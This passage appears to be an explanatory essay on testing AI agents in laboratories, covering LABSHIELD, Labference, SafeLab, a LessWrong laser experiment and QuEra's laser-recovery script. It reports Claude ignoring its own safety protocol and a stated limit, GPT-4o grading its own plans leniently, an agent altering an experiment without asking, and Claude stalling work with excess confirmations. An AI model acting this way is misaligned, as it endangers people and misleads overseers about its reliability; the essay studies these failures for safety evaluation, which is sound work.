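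In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) made models look for the danger themselves. They set up 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, and recorded each scene with cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Each model received the images and an instruction. Depending on the task, it had to go ahead, proceed carefully, stop and alert someone, or refuse.

The models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. They also listed the hazards, rated the danger and wrote a plan in open answers. People trained in the field took the same tests.

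| | Multiple choice | Open answers | Dangerous tasks rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 28.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.1% | 17.6% | 97.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, the average score of 32 models fell by "32.0%" from multiple-choice to open answers. The drop is in percentage points, from about 71 to 39 in the main results. Multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to the other results. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, scored within about a point of GPT-4o on the multiple-choice questions but underrated the danger of nearly every hazardous task.

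Part of the drop comes from stricter marking. One of the measures divides the hazards that the model and the experts both named by all the hazards that either named:

overlap = hazards named by both / hazards named by either

If a scene has two hazards and a model names both, plus two that the experts didn't list, it scores only 50%. But people lost fewer than five points under the same scheme, so strict marking can't explain most of the gap.

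The detailed figures for two of the models are the most useful result for accident prevention. GPT-4o refused 88.1% of instructions that broke the safety rules. When the instruction was acceptable but something in the scene was wrong, such as broken glass or an unsealed bottle, it stopped and raised the alarm only 42.9% of the time. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 83.3% and 53.6%. An agent that makes an honest mistake will usually be in the second situation, carrying out a reasonable request with a hazard present. A test that counted only refusals would have made both models look much safer than they were.

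Sun and colleagues also found that the models gave little attention to transparent glassware, which is a serious weakness in a laboratory. Sharper images helped, and close views from the wrist cameras were more useful for judging hazards than distant ones. Removing the explicit safety rules from the prompt made safety performance much worse.

GPT-4o graded the plans leniently, which is a reason for caution when using one model to test another. It gave its own plans an average score of 78.4% for being safe and workable, but only 32.9% passed a stricter comparison with the experts' plans. For plans written by people, the two figures were 88.4% and 85.4%.

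The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4. Their successors appear to have no published scores but may well have narrowed the gap with people. GPT-5.2 also wrote many of the tasks, which may have helped it get the highest open-answer score. The study gives stronger evidence that multiple-choice results can mislead than it does about how well today's agents would perform. The robot never acted on any of the answers, so the study can't show whether a model that spotted a hazard would have avoided it.

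### Simulated laboratories

A simulation can test what an agent does after something goes wrong. *Labference* (2026), a technical report from November, examines whether a robot bases its next action on what has just happened or on what it had planned. One of its tasks is loading a centrifuge, which spins tubes at high speed and needs equal weights in opposite slots. In a rotor with 12 slots numbered from 0, the slot opposite slot *j* is

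(j + 6) mod 12

Suppose the robot tries to put the first tube in slot 1, but the tube settles in slot 2. The second tube must then go in slot 8 to balance it. A robot that follows its original plan will put the second tube in slot 7 and leave the rotor unbalanced, even though it handled both tubes perfectly.

The first published results are for a simpler task. A sample of unknown weight sits on a balance, and the robot has to bring the reading to a target by adding one of four standard weights. If the target is 180 grams and the balance reads 130, it needs the 50-gram weight. Two trained robot policies, which turn camera images and instructions directly into arm movements, sometimes moved the wrong weight without dropping it. A system driven by a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. A single score for completed tasks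 would not distinguish choosing the wrong weight from dropping the right one. These faults need different remedies, since a better gripper won't correct a wrong choice.

*Labference* also proposes paired tests, in which the instruction and layout stay the same but the balance gives a different reading. The robot passes only if it chooses correctly both times. A robot that always picked the 50-gram weight might pass one test in a pair but never both. The first experiments did not use these pairs. The simulation also pauses while a model generates its response, so slow systems perform better than they would in a real laboratory, where a warm mixture would keep reacting.

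*SafeLab*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, scores how safely a robot reaches its goal. A robot might deliver a beaker to the right place but tilt it enough on the way to spill some of the contents. The 64 tasks cover liquids, instruments and glassware. The benchmark gave each of five robot policies one score for finishing the task and another for finishing it without a safety violation. The second score was more than 30 percentage points lower in all three areas.

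These policies control an arm's movements, while a language-model agent usually decides which movement to ask for, so the result is a warning about equipment that an agent may rely on. An agent could choose the right action, receive an accurate signal that the beaker had arrived, and record a success even though liquid had spilled on the bench. A second program, trained to make small corrections to the movements, raised the rate of safe success by 33 to 43 percentage points in simulation.

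### Replays on a real robot

*SafeLab* also tested whether its simulation predicts real outcomes by replaying 50 simulated runs on physical equipment. The safety result matched in 43 of them (86%). With so few replays, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 73% to 94%.

The seven mismatches matter more than the percentage. If the simulation predicted a spill that didn't happen, the laboratory would lose some time on an unnecessary fix, but if it missed a real spill, a dangerous run would have passed the test. How much the 86% match rate shows also depends on how many runs were safe. If 43 of the 50 had been safe, a simulation that called every run safe would have matched just as often.

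The replays were open-loop, meaning that the robot repeated recorded movements without responding to what happened. This is a good way to test the simulation's physics, because nothing else changes, but it can't show how an agent would react to a spill.

### Plans and behaviour at the bench

In a supervised trial, the agent controls real equipment while a person watches. *Labference* and *SafeLab* both distinguish doing a task from doing it properly, and a physicist's small experiment found a similar difference with real equipment. *I Gave Claude a Laser*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how the physicist connected Claude Opus 4.5 to a power supply, a light meter and a laser diode from a pack of ten that cost $7. Such a diode only glows weakly until the current passes a threshold, above which it produces a laser beam.

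When asked for 5 milliwatts of light, Claude got within 1.3% in all three attempts. The physicist then asked it to estimate the threshold without crossing it. Claude tended to try widely spaced currents first and then narrow the range, so it crossed the threshold almost at once. It did the same when warned that the beam could injure people's eyes.

In six runs, the physicist asked Claude to write a protocol before touching anything. The protocols were detailed and correct. In them, Claude warned against large steps and noted that a reading in milliwatts would suggest the laser was on. Claude then began with a large step every time. The laser came on in five runs, and Claude avoided the beam in the sixth only by accident. In one run, the meter read 6.14 milliwatts after the first step, and Claude took this as the normal background level.

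In one successful run, the physicist told Claude the likely range of the threshold, the correct voltage and a light level at which to stop, and asked for a cautious lower limit instead of the best estimate. Claude increased the current in small steps, noticed the light rising and backed off. But in another run, Claude had the same stopping level and still crossed the threshold three times. This is a strong reason to prefer a limit in the power supply to one in the prompt.

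The experiment was small and used one model, which newer models have since replaced. It is still the clearest public case of an agent passing what amounts to a written safety test, then failing the same test at the instrument minutes later. A laboratory that approved a safety plan from Claude would have learned very little about what Claude was going to do.

### Testing a script without the agent

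A laboratory can avoid some of this uncertainty by using the agent to write a program and then testing the program alone. QuEra did this with a laser in its quantum computing laboratory. The laser has to hold a precise frequency, and a knock or a change in temperature can push it off. An expert used to need five to ten minutes to restore it. The task is hard because the laser can settle on a wrong frequency and look stable there.

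According to noze, four fresh copies of Claude shared the work. One suggested an improvement to the recovery script, another wrote it, a third ran the script on the laser, and the fourth read the log and decided what to change. They repeated this hundreds of times, including overnight. The main improvement replaced a fixed sequence of steps with a decision tree, so the script read the instruments first and adjusted only the controls that mattered.

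QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes the final test, in which the team disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each. The script ran without Claude and was not given the cause of each fault. It recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials, usually within a few seconds and within about 14 seconds for the hardest faults. It reported success only if one signal showed that the laser was stable and a separate measurement showed that it had the right wavelength. It did not report success in any of the five failures. The laser also went off frequency 43 times on its own during the pilot, and the system recovered it every time.

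The script does the same thing whenever it gets the same readings, engineers can read it, and it doesn't change when Anthropic releases a new model. The 700 trials therefore remain useful until someone alters the script or the laser, whereas a similar record for an agent would be out of date after the next model update.

Repeated testing also suits lasers better than chemistry. At the speeds QuEra reports, 700 recoveries take less than three hours and use up no materials. Repeating a one-day synthesis 700 times on one machine would take almost two years, and each run would need new reagents.

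The script can only handle the kinds of fault that its developers and Claude understood. Claude couldn't diagnose hardware failures, so it probably didn't write reliable steps for repairing them. QuEra's engineers also reviewed every step of its development, and their laser specialist stopped Claude more than once from pursuing results that only looked right.

In QuEra's project, Claude often asked for confirmation before doing anything it considered even slightly risky, which held up some experiments all night. QuEra preferred this to too little caution. In the physicist's experiment, by contrast, Claude ignored an explicit safety limit. The two projects used different instructions and software, and possibly different versions of Claude, any of which could explain the contrast. A laboratory shouldn't assume that an agent that was careful in one set-up will be careful in another.

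QuEra also let Claude tune the laser's 12 feedback settings, which keeps the agent involved while the equipment runs. Claude tried about 12,500 combinations, and the system reversed any that made the laser lose its lock. The final settings matched a specialist's on an independent instrument and removed some noise the specialist had missed. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* rightly warns against using the script's record as evidence for this second arrangement. The 695 recoveries show that Claude wrote a good script, but not how it would behave if it made each decision itself.

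### How much a good record proves

Small tests with perfect scores are easy to overrate. The earlier rule of thumb, that *n* clean runs leave a failure rate of about 3/*n* possible, is too rough for a handful of trials. The exact limit, at 95% confidence, is

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In the Carnegie Mellon pilot, the system blocked all six staged faults. With *n* = 6, the formula gives an upper limit of 39% on the miss rate at 95% confidence. A system that missed 39% of such faults would still have a 5% chance of blocking all six. The table gives the same limit for other results.

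| Test | Failures | Failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Staged faults at Carnegie Mellon | 0 of 6 | Up to 39% |
| Choice of weight by the GPT system in *Labference* | 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| Unplanned laser faults at QuEra | 0 of 43 | Up to 7% |
| Staged laser faults at QuEra | 5 of 700 | 0.2% to 1.7% |

These figures assume that the trials are independent and are a random sample of the situations the system will meet, and either assumption could be wrong. The Carnegie Mellon team chose its six faults, and a different six might have been harder. At QuEra, the five failures had the same cause, a condition of the test equipment. If that condition came back and nobody noticed, the script might fail many times in a row, so a steady rate of 0.7% would be misleading.

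The failure rate also depends on the mix of faults. QuEra tested each type equally often, but some types may be far more common than others in a working laser. If one type had caused all five failures, the script would have failed in 5% of the tests of that type. On a laser that mostly had that type of fault, it would then fail much more often than the overall figure suggests.

A low rate of false success reports is especially hard to establish. The script never reported a false success, but only five trials failed, so there were few chances for it to do so. The separate wavelength measurement is the better reason to trust the script's reports, because it catches a laser that has settled in the wrong place.

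Small failure rates add up over a long protocol, as small rates of false reports do. If each of 50 steps works 99% of the time and failures are independent, only about 60% of runs will finish without a failure. For 99% of runs to finish without one, each step would have to work about 99.98% of the time, and demonstrating that rate would take roughly 15,000 steps without a failure. Many robot benchmarks test single steps, which can make an agent look much more reliable than it will be over a whole day's work. Most failed steps waste time or material without hurting anyone, and some can be repeated.

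Serious accidents are the hardest to rule out by testing. To show that fewer than one run in 1,000 causes a fire, a laboratory would need about 3,000 runs without a fire, which would be too dangerous to attempt with flammable liquids. For such hazards, it makes more sense to test the safeguards, for example by checking that the heater shuts off at its limit, and to keep quantities small enough that a failure would do little harm.

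### Giving access in stages

Since no single test settles the matter, a laboratory can increase an agent's access gradually and collect evidence at each stage. With a liquid handler, it might proceed like this:

1. The agent reads sensors and logs but sends no commands.
2. It proposes commands for work with water, and a person approves each one.
3. It runs approved types of protocol alone, using water or food dye, while staff introduce faults without warning.
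4. It works with low-hazard reagents within fixed limits, and a person approves anything new.

The trapped-ion system described earlier already uses a version of this, with automatic approval for routine scripts and human approval for sensitive actions. Under these conditions, the agent extended the time for which an ion kept its quantum state from about 180 microseconds to 1.5 milliseconds, according to QLab at the University of Maryland. A laboratory could begin with human approval for every script and switch to automatic approval for one type of script at a time.

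An agent's access includes the decisions it can make as well as the devices it can control. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* compares two of Anthropic's partner pilots. At the University of Washington, an agent monitored a reaction that copies DNA and asked a researcher whether to stop it. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent repeated its dye dilution without asking anyone. The essay argues that repeating the dilution this way required three separate permissions: to judge a result, to use up material and to alter the experiment. It might be reasonable to let an agent judge results long before letting it alter experiments.

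The faults in the third stage are the most informative part of the testing. Staff could swap two bottles of dye, unplug a sensor, interrupt a command halfway or leave an old reading on the screen. The essay recommends reporting the results of such tests separately. Suppose an agent completes 995 of 1,000 runs safely, but only 20 of the runs contain a fault. If all five failures are among those 20, the agent scores 99.5% overall but is unsafe in a quarter of the runs with a fault.

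Few standard tests of this kind exist yet. Anthropic plans to develop more safety evaluations with its partners while the Model Hardware Standard is in preview, and to publish what it learns when it releases the standard openly. Until then, laboratories mostly have to design their own tests.

Test results apply only to the combination of model, instructions, software, equipment and materials that was tested. Changing the solvent or replacing the camera may matter as much as updating the model. Repeating every test after each change would be impractical, but the laboratory can rerun a fixed set of tests that use the most revealing faults. If the agent misses a fault it used to catch, it should go back to needing approval for each command until someone finds out why.
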